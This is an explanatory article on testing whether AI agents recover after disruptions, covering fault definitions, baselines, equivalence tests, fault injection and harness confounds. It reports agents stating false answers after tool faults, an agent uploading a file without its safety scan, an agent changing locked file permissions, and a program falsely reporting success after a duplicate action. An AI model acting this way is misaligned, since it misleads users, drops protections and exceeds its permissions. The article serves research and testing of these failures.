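# Testing whether AI systems recover after disruptions

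## What it means for an AI system to recover

Recovery testing means deliberately disrupting a working system and observing whether and how quickly its performance returns to its earlier level. Engineers have long tested computers and networks this way, and researchers now apply the method to AI systems in use, from software agents to robots and vehicles. A disruption is a temporary or permanent event that removes or corrupts something the system relies on, such as a sensor, a message or a database connection.

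Suppose an online shop uses a language-model agent to answer customers' questions about their orders. The agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action and reads the result until it has an answer. It acts by calling tools, which are ordinary software such as a database, a file system or a web service. At 10:00 the connection to the order database drops. The agent looks up an order, gets nothing back, writes "no such order" in its notes and books a replacement parcel. The connection returns a minute later. When the customer writes again at 10:20, the agent reads its own note instead of querying the database and repeats that the order does not exist.

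An AI system may recover some time after a disruption ends, or never, so the end of the disruption and the recovery are separate events. For example, a disruption might last one minute, and the agent might still not have recovered after twenty.

A single brief fault can do lasting damage to an AI agent's work. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran six models through 24 multi-step tasks and made one tool call go wrong in each disrupted run. Later calls worked normally, so nothing outside the agent prevented recovery. A run counted as recovered if it left the simulated environment in the same final state as the same model's undisrupted run. When a tool was reported as missing, 39.9% of runs recovered. The fair comparison is 63.3% rather than 100%, because two undisrupted runs of the same task often end differently too. Runs with timeouts, renamed parameters or corrupted values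 stayed within that ordinary variation, so the experiment detected no lasting damage from those faults.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) covers a case closer to the shop's. One of the nine faults it tested was a "database is locked" error, after which each retry had a 50% chance of succeeding. The four agents gave the correct answer in 55.3% of these runs. In 38.6% they reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result, and in 6.1% they asserted something false. The paper graded the agents against the true answers rather than against their own results in undisrupted runs, so some of the failures may come from tasks the agents would have failed without the error.

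### Fault, error and failure

Dependability engineering, the discipline concerned with whether people can justifiably trust a system's service, distinguishes between failures, errors and faults, words that people use almost interchangeably in everyday speech. The usual reference, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), defines a failure as the event in which the delivered service deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or supposed cause of an error.

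In the shop, the lost connection is the fault, the false note is the error, and the failure is the wrong answer the customer receives. These labels depend on where one draws the system's boundary. For the database, the lost connection is itself a failure to deliver service, which then reaches the agent as an external fault. Anyone who reports a recovery test therefore has to say which system they tested.

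An error does not always cause a failure. The agent may overwrite the false note before anyone asks about the order, or nobody may ask. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports how often agents recovered when hardware faults corrupted a model's output. They recovered from between 3.3% and 25.9% of malformed tool calls, either because they saw that the intended change had not happened or because they compared the call with the tool's specification and rewrote it. They never recovered when the model repeated a single token until it hit its output limit, but that result partly reflects the benchmark's rule of ending any run that makes no progress.

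"Correct" is hard to define for an AI system because no specification lists the right output for every question a customer might ask. *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao et al., 2024) therefore treats any deviation from expected performance as a failure. This definition is easier to apply to a learned system, but the result depends on how well the tester has measured expected performance.

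### Losing little, and coming back

Four properties describe how much performance a system loses and whether it regains it. The table applies them to the same one-minute outage.

| Property | Effect on performance | The shop's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Little loss within a given range of disturbances | Nearly all answers stay right, because the agent also has a recent copy of most orders |
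| Fault tolerance | No loss that a user can see | A second database takes over and customers get the usual answers |
| Graceful degradation | A limited loss | The agent still answers general questions and asks customers with order queries to wait |
| Recovery | A loss, followed by a return | Answers go wrong for a while and then become as good as before |

A test in which performance never drops gives evidence of robustness or fault tolerance, but not of recovery, because the system had nothing to recover from. Paglioni, Troxell and colleagues (2026) similarly observe in *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach* that infrastructure's response to failure becomes visible only after reliability fails.

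"Resilience" is the term most likely to mislead here because authors use it for different mixtures of the four. *Resilient-Native and Intelligent Next-Generation Wireless Systems* (2025) distinguishes a robust design, which holds performance steady under foreseen stress, from a resilient one, which is built to recover quickly because some failures will happen anyway. *Resilience in Trustworthy Wireless Systems* (2026), in the same field, treats robustness as a component of resilience, alongside adaptability, survivability and recoverability. *Trustworthy Edge AI* (2026) includes graceful degradation in resilience and adds learning from past disruptions. One of the five engineering definitions that Paglioni and colleagues collect also covers preventing the bad event.

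These differences affect scores as well as vocabulary. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of measures, describes resilience as withstanding, adapting to and recovering from disruptive events. Its metric for multi-step task resilience is the number of tasks in which the agent recovers from its initial errors, divided by the total number of multi-step tasks. Under that formula, an agent that never made an error would score zero. Comparing two systems' resilience scores therefore requires knowing what the numerator and denominator count.

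### The performance curve and its endings

A performance curve plots a system's performance over time before, during and after a disruption. It starts at the baseline, the level the system holds over repeated undisrupted runs, with its normal variation. Once the disruption starts, the curve begins to drop, either immediately or after a delay, until it reaches its lowest point. It then rises and settles at a steady level, which may differ from the baseline.

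The curve measures different things for different systems. For agents, it often shows the share of tasks solved. Each task yields only a success or a failure, so the tester needs many tasks at each stage to draw the curve. For a learned controller, a trained function that turns sensor readings into commands for a motor or steering system, the curve might show the distance from the planned path.

*Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment* (2026) points out that when the curve is reduced to one number, such as the total performance lost between the drop and the return, the longest or deepest stage dominates that number. A system that loses half its performance for ten minutes gets the same total as one that loses a twentieth for a hundred minutes, though their users would hardly consider the two disruptions equal. Formulas for recovery time have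 their own problems and need separate treatment.

The performance curve can also dip more than once. Rimawi (2025), in *Green Resilience of Cyber-Physical Systems*, studied how disruptions such as darkness affect an industrial robot that learns to classify objects from human demonstrations and keeps learning while it works. Rimawi's model has a steady state, a disruptive state and a final state. Performance can fall again in the final state, after the disruption is over, because of catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning displaces older learning. A test that ended when the lights came back on would miss this second dip.

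After a disruption, performance may return fully (to within the baseline's normal variation), partly, or not at all. Classical engineering assumes one steady state and measures how long a system takes to return to it. Paglioni and colleagues explain that ecologists allow for several stable states and measure how large a disturbance a system can absorb before it moves to another. A partial return that holds steady seems to fit the ecologists' view better, because the system has stopped recovering and settled into a worse state.

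Performance may also end above the baseline. Mishra and colleagues describe AI systems as repairable systems that can come back "better than new", because developers intend each release to outperform the last. But if the operator installs a new model during the repair, the curve covers two different systems, and the higher level is not evidence that the old one could recover.

The remaining possibility is that the system returns to its earlier level of performance by a different method. Kaynar and colleagues normally barred their agents from changing file permissions. When they allowed it on 24 tasks in which permissions blocked access, the share of correct runs by one model, DeepSeek-V4, rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. This counts as recovery in a test environment, but the same action could be a security breach in a company where somebody had locked the file for a reason.

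### What carries damage past the end of a disruption

A system that retained no information from one moment to the next would recover as soon as its inputs returned to normal. Agents retain a lot of information, and the shop's agent had four places where the damage could persist.

The effects of a disruption can persist in an AI system's stored memory. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) follows a false record as it enters a claim, then a plan, then an answer, and finally a new memory. Deleting the original record leaves everything derived from it in place. The paper's repair method traces these dependencies and reruns only the affected steps that bear on the answer. On 150 constructed cases, it produced a correct new answer 85.3% of the time, against 77.3% for a rival method in which a language model judges what to repair. But its repairs were less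 durable. When the agent used the repaired memory again, the failure recurred at a rate of 26.6%, against 12.1% for the rival. In a robot that learns as it works, the model's parameters serve as the stored memory.

A disruption can keep affecting a model within a single conversation if its text remains in the model's context, which is everything the model reads before producing its next output. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) tested seven open-weight models by having a simulated user press a wrong answer and then withdraw it. Retractions, reset instructions and requests to self-check all left the earlier text in place, and each restored undisturbed behaviour in only two or three of 14 combinations of model and question set. Removing the earlier text restored undisturbed behaviour in all 14. The models were small and the questions were multiple-choice, so the exact figures may not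 apply to larger agents.

It can also be hard to tell whether memory or context is keeping an agent from recovering. In *Layered Mutability* (2026), researchers changed an agent's description of itself, let the agent collect 50 memory items and then restored the original description. One model's answers ended up further from normal than when only the description had changed. The paper acknowledges that leftover memory or the model's sensitivity to any change in its context could explain this.

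A disruption can also continue to affect an agent through its queue of unfinished work, though this has been studied less. When the connection returns, the agent may use outdated information to answer customers who wrote to the shop during the outage. If it sent a refund order twice because the first attempt seemed to fail, both may now go through. Conventional software has similar problems. Avižienis and colleagues list unterminated threads and unreleased file locks among the conditions that build up until a program slows down or stops.

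Correcting the agent's notes will not bring back the replacement parcel. Wang and colleagues state that their rollback covers only the agent's own records and cannot undo an irreversible effect outside them. These effects need a compensating action, such as recalling the parcel, but for some no such action exists.

### Service, competence and safety

An agent has resumed service once its connection returns and it replies to customers again, but it has regained its competence only when its replies are as good as they were before. Avižienis and colleagues make a related distinction between timing failures, where the service comes too early or too late, and content failures, where the information is wrong. They use the term "service restoration" only for a return to correct service. Operators often use "restored" more loosely, for a system that responds, and a monitor that checks only for responses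 cannot detect whether they are correct.

In an example from Kaynar and colleagues, a faulty read returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported revenue of 32,000 dollars instead of 48,750. The tool had responded and the answer was in the expected form. Partial data looks more like normal service than an open refusal of access does, and across their four agents it led to false answers more often, in 38.3% of runs compared with 15.3%.

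Safety is a separate requirement, and it applies throughout recovery, not only at the end. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) describes an agent that must scan a file and verify an authorisation before uploading it. When the scanner becomes unavailable, one agent finds another scanner and then uploads the file, while another uploads it directly, without an equivalent check. Both would get the same score on a measure of task success, although the second agent has dropped the protection the scan was meant to provide.

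An agent can also stay safe without recovering. If the shop's agent had booked nothing and told the customer that it could not reach the order database, it would have failed at its task for that minute but stayed in a safe state. Engineers use that term for a condition in which a system can wait without causing unacceptable harm.

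## Setting the baseline and deciding what counts as recovered

To judge whether the shop's agent has recovered, a tester needs to know its baseline performance and how close to that baseline it has to come. The tester measures the baseline in clean runs, where the same system does the same task with no disruption. The tester should set the recovery criterion, the rule for when performance counts as restored, before the test, because someone who has seen the results can nearly always find a rule that the system passes.

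### Why one clean run is not enough

An agent may succeed at a task in one run and fail in the next even without a disruption. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, the same model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. If the second run had contained a fault, a tester might have blamed the fault for the whole drop.

Averaging over many tasks reduces this variation but does not remove it. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran twelve configurations of coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software problems. The best of the ten runs scored 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points higher than the worst, depending on the configuration. Setting the model's temperature to zero, which in theory makes it choose the same words every time, did not make the runs identical. They usually diverged within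 the first 1% of the text, and a small difference in wording could lead to a different first command and then to the opposite outcome.

Using a single clean run as the baseline can therefore make harmless faults look harmful. Kraishan notes that three of the four faults in the experiment would have looked damaging by that standard.

To estimate normal variation, the tester repeats the clean run of every task and records the overall score for each repetition and how often each task succeeds. The overall score can stay steady even when results on individual tasks vary. *AgentLens* (2026) repeated one coding agent's evaluation five times, and the agent's quality index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. Yet of the 32 test cases, 15 passed every time, one failed every time, and 16 passed in some runs and failed in others. A single failure under disruption is therefore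 weak evidence that the disruption caused it, unless it occurs on one of the 15 cases that always passed.

If a language model grades the runs, its grades vary too. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), grading the same recorded runs three times produced standard deviations of 0.79 and 0.95 points in two models' success rates. Rerunning the agents from scratch produced standard deviations of 0.70 and 1.21 points, so the grader may account for much of what looks like variation in the agent.

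The number of repetitions needed depends on the size of the loss the tester wants to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, it takes about nine runs of the whole task set on each side to detect a two-point difference and 36 to detect a one-point difference. Results on a single task can be much noisier. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each on one machine-learning task. Comparisons based on three runs of each pairing put the weaker one ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

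### Correct answers, clean runs and the level just before

A tester can compare a disrupted run with the benchmark's correct answer, an undisrupted run of the same system, or the system's performance just before the disruption.

Comparing a system's answer with the correct one shows whether the user got what they needed. But if the answer is wrong, the comparison can't distinguish a system that failed to recover from one that could never do the task. The experiment by Kaynar and colleagues has this limitation.

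Comparing a system with its own clean run avoids that problem, but it can count a mistake as recovery. If the shop's agent sends the wrong parcel in both runs, the runs match. The result also depends on what the tester compares. Kraishan compared end states and points out that when the agent reads a wrong value but never writes it, the agent's report changes while the end state stays intact. The shop's agent could misread a delivery date and give it to the customer while every record in the database stays correct. A comparison of end states would pass this run, so the tester should also check the final message.

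Performance just before the disruption is often the only baseline for a live system, since nobody can replay the same hour without the fault. Using this baseline assumes that performance would have stayed at that level without the fault. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka warn that the builds, load and routing behind a hosted model can change at any time, even when the user has fixed the model's name. If the provider changes something during the outage, the tester will attribute the effect to the fault. The questions may also get harder during the day, or performance may already have been poor in the last hour before the fault, in which case returning to that level is weak evidence of recovery.

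Where possible, the tester can run an undisturbed copy of the system on similar tasks at the same time. In a test environment, alternating clean and disrupted runs helps ensure that any drift affects both. The scoring program must also stay fixed. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the filter that extracts answers from a model's output, and the measured accuracy of the same output on a set of arithmetic problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

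### The conditional recovery rate

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) pairs each disrupted run with a clean run of the same task under the same random seed. Its conditional recovery rate is the share of tasks solved in the clean run that the system also solves under disruption. If C is 1 when the clean run succeeds and 0 otherwise, and F is the same for the disrupted run, the rate is the sum of C × F over all pairs, divided by the sum of C.

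Suppose a tester runs 100 paired tasks and gets these counts:

| | Solved under the fault | Not solved under the fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved in the clean run | 44 | 36 | 80 |
| Not solved in the clean run | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 46 | 54 | 100 |

The unconditional rate is 46 out of 100 tasks, or 46%. Those 100 tasks include 20 that the system failed even without the fault. The conditional rate excludes those 20 and is 44 out of 80, or 55%.

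The conditional rate leaves out the two tasks that the system solved only under the fault. The fault probably did not help, so the system probably solves these tasks in some runs and not in others, and the same may be true of some of the 36 losses. If every task had an 80% chance of success in any run and the fault had no effect, the conditional rate would be about 80%, not 100%. To find the right comparison, the tester can make a second clean run and calculate the same rate between the two clean runs. If the system again solved 72 of the 80 tasks it solved in the first clean run, the tester would compare 55% with 90%.

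The rate is undefined when no clean run succeeds. This happened with one of the 12 test workflows in *UndoBench*, where all 240 clean runs failed. The rate can also make a weak system look better than it is, because that system faces the fault only on the easy tasks it can do. Any report should therefore also give the clean success rate and the unconditional rate, and a comparison of two systems should use tasks that both can solve.

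### Why "no significant difference" does not show recovery

Suppose the shop's agent answers 90% of questions correctly before an outage and 88% after it. A conventional significance test calculates how likely a gap at least this large would be if the true level had not changed. A non-significant result means the data are consistent with no change, but they may be equally consistent with a serious loss. With 20 questions before the outage and 20 after, even a fall from 18 correct answers to 14 is not significant at the usual 5% level. A tester who treated a non-significant result as proof of recovery could get the desired result by running very few trials. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* calls this reading a fundamental misinterpretation that persists in the life sciences despite repeated warnings.

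Equivalence testing requires evidence for the claim that nothing important has changed. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the common procedure, called two one-sided tests. The tester first sets a margin, such as five points, based on the smallest difference that would matter. One test checks for a fall at least that large, and the other for a rise at least that large. If the tester can rule out both at the 5% level, the two levels can be called equivalent within the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −5 and +5. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side.

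With n independent trials on each side, the standard error of the difference is the square root of (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.12) / n. The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors above and below the observed difference of −2 points.

| Trials on each side | Standard error | 90% interval | Recovery within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.1 points | −7.1 to +3.1 | Not shown |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | −4.3 to +0.3 | Shown |

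A conventional test would find "no significant difference" in both cases because both intervals include zero. With 200 trials, however, the agent may have lost seven points, so that test is too small to show whether it recovered.

Even with 1,000 trials, chance can affect the result. If the true loss is two points, only three points of the margin remain for random error, and the tester needs about 1,350 trials on each side for an 80% chance of showing recovery. If there is no true loss, about 620 trials on each side are enough.

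A recovery claim needs only the first of the two tests, since a system that scores ten points above its baseline after a disruption has still recovered. Statisticians call this one-sided version a non-inferiority test. The second test is still worth running because an unexplained improvement suggests that the baseline was wrong or that somebody changed the system.

Average scores can also match even when results on individual tasks have changed. Singh compared two compressed versions of the same model on 1,000 arithmetic problems and found accuracies only 0.58 percentage points apart, although 9.1% of the problems went from right to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to right. An agent could return to 90% while failing customers it used to serve well. A tester could detect this by listing the tasks gained and lost, provided they also know how many tasks change between two runs without a disruption.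 *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) reports that web agents' results on individual tasks can differ considerably between runs with nearly identical success rates.

### Choosing the margin

The margin should depend on the consequences of a loss. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from medicine, where researchers measure back pain on a 100-millimetre scale and treat nine millimetres as the smallest important difference because that is where patients begin to feel "slightly better" rather than "equal". Similarly, if the shop's agent answers 1,000 questions a day, a margin of five points allows up to 50 more wrong answers a day, so the shop has to decide whether its staff could correct that many.

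Some researchers derive margins from the data instead. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a margin of three points on a 100-point scale, partly because this is about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores. That approach is risky in a recovery test because a more erratic system can lose more performance and still pass. Testers should base the margin on how much loss users can accept, and use normal variation to decide how many trials to run.

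A small change in the margin can reverse the conclusion. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of language models by their prediction error. Five pairs were equivalent at a margin of 0.02, and all ten were at 0.03. It is therefore good practice to report results at nearby margins too. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) does this, using margins of three and seven points alongside its main margin of five. The main margin still has to be made public before the results. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original, and none had stated a numerical margin in advance.

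With a wide margin, a difference can be statistically detectable but still too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026) compared models on English and Korean puzzles with a margin of ten points. Four models showed statistically detectable differences, but none was larger than 4.8 points, so they still counted as equivalent. Whether a margin is reasonable depends on the use. Ten points would be too wide for a shop that can tolerate only 50 extra errors in 1,000 answers.

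### Holding the level

A system can reach the required level once by luck. Suppose the shop's agent is stuck at 80% accuracy, and the tester checks it in blocks of 20 questions and declares recovery after the first block with at least 18 correct answers. Each block has about a 21% chance of passing, so over ten blocks the tester has about a 90% chance of declaring a recovery that has not happened. Requiring three passing blocks in a row reduces that chance to about 6%.

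The stricter rule also makes it harder for a system that has recovered to pass. An agent back at 90% passes each block only 68% of the time, so it may take a long time to pass three in a row. Larger blocks and a threshold slightly below the baseline both help. If a block has 100 questions and passing requires 85 correct answers, an agent at 90% passes 96% of the time and an agent at 80% passes 13% of the time.

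Retries cause a similar problem. One coding agent tested by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4% of its tasks on the first attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once, but only 15.5% all five times. If a test counts an agent as recovered when any attempt after a disruption succeeds, it measures something closer to the 52.9% than to the 34.4% success rate that a user who asks once would get.

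The holding period also has to last until the system next uses what it stored during the disruption. The shop's agent could answer new customers correctly from 10:01 onwards and still repeat its false note at 10:20. The test should therefore include questions about orders the agent handled during the outage as well as new ones.

### Counting tasks, not trials

The calculation with 1,000 trials assumed that they were independent. But testers often reach such numbers by running 50 tasks 20 times each, and runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. *GYROval* (2026) gives the standard correction from survey statistics, the design effect, which is 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. With 20 runs and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 10.5, so 1,000 trials provide about as much information as 95 independent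 ones. If the tester used different tasks before and after the outage, the 90% interval widens from (−4.3, +0.3) to roughly (−9.5, +5.5), and the same percentages no longer show recovery.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends averaging the repeated runs of each question, then calculating the standard error across those averages. If the same tasks appear before and after the disruption, the tester can also take the difference for each task, which removes variation caused by some tasks being harder than others.

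Running each task more times reduces the variance of the average score, but there is a limit. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Two runs per question instead of one cut the variance by a third, and four cut it by half. More runs can never cut it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining third comes from which questions were chosen for the test.

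Sah and colleagues had this problem with their 12 test workflows. Two recovery methods differed by 10.7 points in conditional recovery rate, and each was measured on 802 pairs with a successful clean run. If all those pairs had been independent, the 95% interval for the difference would have been about 6 to 16 points. Resampling whole workflows instead of single runs gave an interval of 0 to 24 points, so it is unclear whether the better method would have any advantage on other workflows.

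Even the corrected methods become unreliable with few tasks. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 clusters (here, tasks) for the usual cluster-corrected standard errors. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that the normal approximation behind most error bars is inadequate below a few hundred data points. A tester with a fixed budget should therefore run each task often enough to see whether it is stable, and spend the rest on new tasks.

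## Injecting the disruption

Once the baseline and the recovery criterion are set, the tester can disrupt the system through fault injection, which means causing a chosen fault at a chosen point to observe the response. Because the tester knows what went wrong and when, they can compare the disrupted run with a clean one and repeat the test on another system.

### Designing the fault

A fault description such as "the order database fails" is too vague for a second tester to repeat the test. A full description covers six choices.

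| Choice | Possible values | The shop's outage |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A tool, a message, a stored memory, a sensor, the program that runs the agent | The order database |
| Place | Every use of the target, or only some calls or records | Queries about orders, but not about stock |
| Moment | A step in the task or a time | The agent's first order query |
| Severity | From a slight delay to no response, or from one missing row to all of them | No response |
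| Duration | A number of seconds or of calls | One minute |
| Persistence | Transient, intermittent or permanent | Transient |

A transient fault goes away by itself, an intermittent fault comes and goes, and a permanent fault lasts until somebody repairs it. Retrying makes sense after a transient fault but wastes time after a permanent one. Kaynar and colleagues made timeouts, network errors and the locked database transient, and made every retry fail after the other six faults. They also built an alternative route to the answer into every task. Without one, no agent could solve the task under a permanent fault, and the test could only show whether the agent reports the problem.

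The tester can set the duration of an outage in seconds or in calls. A 20-second outage has no effect if the agent spends those 20 seconds composing a reply. If the next three calls fail instead, any agent that keeps making calls will encounter the fault, but the outage will last longer for a slow agent than for a fast one.

### Varying one fault before combining several

A test at a single duration can miss the point where a system starts to fail. Suppose the shop's database software retries for 30 seconds before it reports an error. A 20-second outage then causes only a delay, and a tester who stopped there might conclude that outages are harmless. Testing outages of 10, 20, 40 and 80 seconds would show that errors begin somewhere between 20 and 40 seconds. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a test of agents under production-like stress, used fault rates of 0 and 20%, which can show that faults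 reduce performance but not where the decline begins.

Tests should also vary the severity of the fault, because a more severe fault sometimes does less harm. Kaynar and colleagues kept the injection point fixed and changed only what the tool returned. Agents answered correctly in 42.0% of runs when they received misleading partial data and in 55.6% when they received an empty result, probably because an empty result makes an agent look elsewhere. Testing only the most severe fault would not show that milder ones are safe.

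Testers should inject single faults before combinations, because the loss from a combination is hard to attribute to particular faults. Suppose a database outage and an outdated memory together lower the accuracy of the shop's agent by 40 points, while each alone lowers it by 10. The combination then lowers accuracy by 20 points more than the sum of the two, perhaps because the agent normally relies on its memory when the database is down. Measuring this takes four conditions: no fault, each fault alone, and both together. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because nine types of fault form 36 pairs, and each pair has 81 versions if every fault has three durations and three severities. Results from single faults can show which pairs are worth testing.

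When a test injects repeated faults, the system may still carry damage from the previous one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a benchmark, *A Comprehensive Benchmarking Analysis of Fault Recovery in Stream Processing Frameworks* (Vogel et al., 2024), in which Vogel and colleagues repeatedly killed parts of three systems that process continuous streams of data. Jarmak reports that the effect of a failure changed from one injection to the next, and that the measurements contradicted earlier published comparisons of the systems. Jarmak therefore recommends injecting several faults within one continuing run, and also single faults in separate runs that start clean. The results should keep the order of the faults, because an average would hide a third outage that lasted longer than the first.

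### The injection layer

Most tests of tool-using agents put a layer of software between the agent and its tools. It handles each call as follows:

1. Receive the call and note the tool, the arguments and the step.
2. Compare the call with the fault rule, such as "the first query to the orders table", and check whether the fault is still active.
3. If the rule matches, return the prepared response. Otherwise, pass the call to the real tool and return its result unchanged.
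4. Log the call, any result from the real tool, what the agent received, and whether the rule matched.

*AgentCheck* (2026), a workbench for testing agents, uses this kind of layer to change tool responses and record the run. For a robot, the layer can sit between the sensors and the controller and replace the sensor readings.

The rule also has to state whether the real tool runs. In *ReliabilityBench*, some faults return an error message without running the tool, while others run the tool and alter its result. The difference matters much more for an action than for a query. If the shop's booking tool reports a timeout, a retry is right if the parcel was not booked, but sends a second parcel if it was. A tool can also report success for an action that never happened. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) blocked a change to a flight reservation while the tool still returned "success".

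Prepared error messages can also differ from real ones. To avoid this, Kaynar and colleagues removed the permissions on an actual file, so that the operating system produced the "permission denied" error.

### Chosen points and random faults

A tester can inject a fault at a fixed point in the task or with some probability on every call. Kraishan took over the code behind the tools so that a fault could occur only at one chosen step. Fixed points make systems easier to compare, but the tester learns only about the points they thought of.

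Some of the moments when a disruption does the most damage are too brief to hit by chance. Jarmak recommends five points around any action with an outside effect at which to kill the program that runs the agent. The table lists these points for the shop's replacement parcel.

| The program dies | State of the parcel | Correct behaviour after the restart |
|---|---|---|
| Before it sends the request | Not booked | Send the request |
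| After sending, before the courier accepts | Not booked yet, though the request may still arrive | Check with the courier before sending again |
| After the courier accepts, before the confirmation arrives | Booked, but the program does not know | Find the existing booking |
| After the confirmation arrives, before the program saves it | Booked, but the record is lost | Find the existing booking |
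| After the program saves the confirmation | Booked and recorded | Continue without booking again |

If a task takes 60 seconds and the gap between the courier's acceptance and the saved record lasts 50 milliseconds, a kill at a random time hits the gap about once in 1,200 runs. Random faults can still reveal weaknesses nobody anticipated, and testers can use them to estimate average losses in service if their rates match those of real faults. Jarmak uses both methods but does not accept random kills as a replacement for the five fixed ones.

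In one of Jarmak's demonstrations, a simple program crashed after requesting a merge of code changes but before recording that the merge was complete. After restarting, it requested the merge again and reported success. A version that recorded the planned merge before requesting it made only one request, marked the run as failed and called for a human. A test that scored only reported success would have rated the first program higher.

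Jarmak argues more broadly that recovery must be established by measurement. A diagram with an arrow from a checkpoint to a restart is only a hypothesis about what the running system will do. Testers should write down the expected behavior before injecting the fault, for example that after a kill during ticket creation, the run resumes without creating a second ticket. This advice is sound, but Jarmak acknowledges that most of the evidence for it comes from databases, stream processing and cluster software rather than agents. The demonstrations on agent software cover few configurations, and Jarmak presents them as illustrations.

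### Checking the injector

An injector can fail to cause any disruption, and the system under test will then appear to recover perfectly. Jarmak therefore requires the program's exit status to confirm each kill, and treats a run without that confirmation as invalid rather than as a pass.

A fault can fire without changing what the agent receives. Kaynar and colleagues' partial-data fault fired in 307 runs, but in 84 of them the call returned something the fault could not degrade, such as a single row. The log should therefore show whether the result the agent received differed from the real one. The 38.3% rate of false answers for this fault includes such runs, so the rate among agents that received incomplete data is probably higher.

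The fault should also fire only as often as intended. A rule that looks for the word "orders" may also match a query to a table called "orders_archive". Retries need their own rule, because an agent may word the same request differently the second time. For example, He and colleagues match a blocked reservation change by the reservation, flights, cabin and payment method, so a reworded retry still counts as the same request.

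Each run needs a fresh copy of the environment. If one run books a parcel and the next starts from the same records, the second agent finds a booking it never made. Locked files, altered permissions and anything else the injector changed would also carry over.

The same inputs should produce the same fault, but fixing the random seed does not always ensure this. If the injector draws one random number per call, an agent that makes one extra call shifts every later draw and meets different faults. Tying each draw to the task, the tool and the number of earlier calls to that tool reduces the problem.

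A run with the injector installed but inactive should match the baseline. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) checks this with a null injector that passes every call through unchanged. Attacks need a stricter comparison, with harmless text of the same length, because any added text can change an agent's behaviour.

### When the agent never meets the fault

An agent chooses which tools to call, so it affects whether a fault reaches it. In 118 of Kaynar and colleagues' 2,100 disrupted runs, the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault.

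A careless agent can look robust to an outage because it uses the failed tool less often. Suppose two agents each handle 100 questions while a database is down. One queries the database for 90 of them, while the other queries it for 50 and answers the rest from its notes. If both fail 40% of the questions on which they encounter the fault, the first agent fails 36 questions because of the outage and the second fails only 20. The second agent handles the fault no better than the first, and checking the database less often may cause other mistakes.

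Counting only the runs in which the fault fired removes that advantage but introduces another bias. The second agent queries the database only when its notes are not enough, so the 50 questions on which the fault fired may be harder than the rest. Comparing its results on those 50 with its clean runs on all 100 would then exaggerate the damage.

To avoid this problem, the tester can have the inactive injector log each call in the clean runs that the rule would have matched. Clean and disrupted runs are under the same conditions until the fault fires, so the clean runs with a matching call are a fair comparison for the disrupted runs in which the fault fired. This comparison measures the fault's effect on one agent. To compare two agents, the tester can start both from the same recorded history, ending with the faulty response, although neither agent will then have made the earlier decisions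 itself. The report should also give the average result over all runs, including those in which the fault never fired, because that is what users experience.

Agents that receive the same fault may not face the same test. After the blocked reservation change in *SSCBench*, one agent might look up the reservation before telling the customer that the flight has changed, and another only afterwards. In 44 of the 1,191 disrupted runs by He and colleagues, which covered four kinds of fault, the agent relied on the false information and evidence against it appeared at some point. In 27 of those 44, the evidence came after the agent first used the affected information, so only the other 17 show an agent disregarding evidence it already had.

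### Recovery by the harness

The harness, the software that runs a test, can also recover from faults for the agent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on customer-service tasks and on questions that require web browsing and file handling. Its fault robustness score is accuracy under injected faults divided by accuracy without them, capped at 1. Most models scored close to 1, and the paper concludes that models "handle genuine technical failures gracefully".

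The published pseudocode gives reason to doubt that conclusion. The injector selects 20% of calls for a fault, but before passing the fault to the agent, it makes up to three recovery attempts of its own, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent sees the fault only if all three fail, which happens with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 10.5%. The harness therefore repairs 89.5% of the selected faults, and the agent sees a fault in only 2.1% of all calls.

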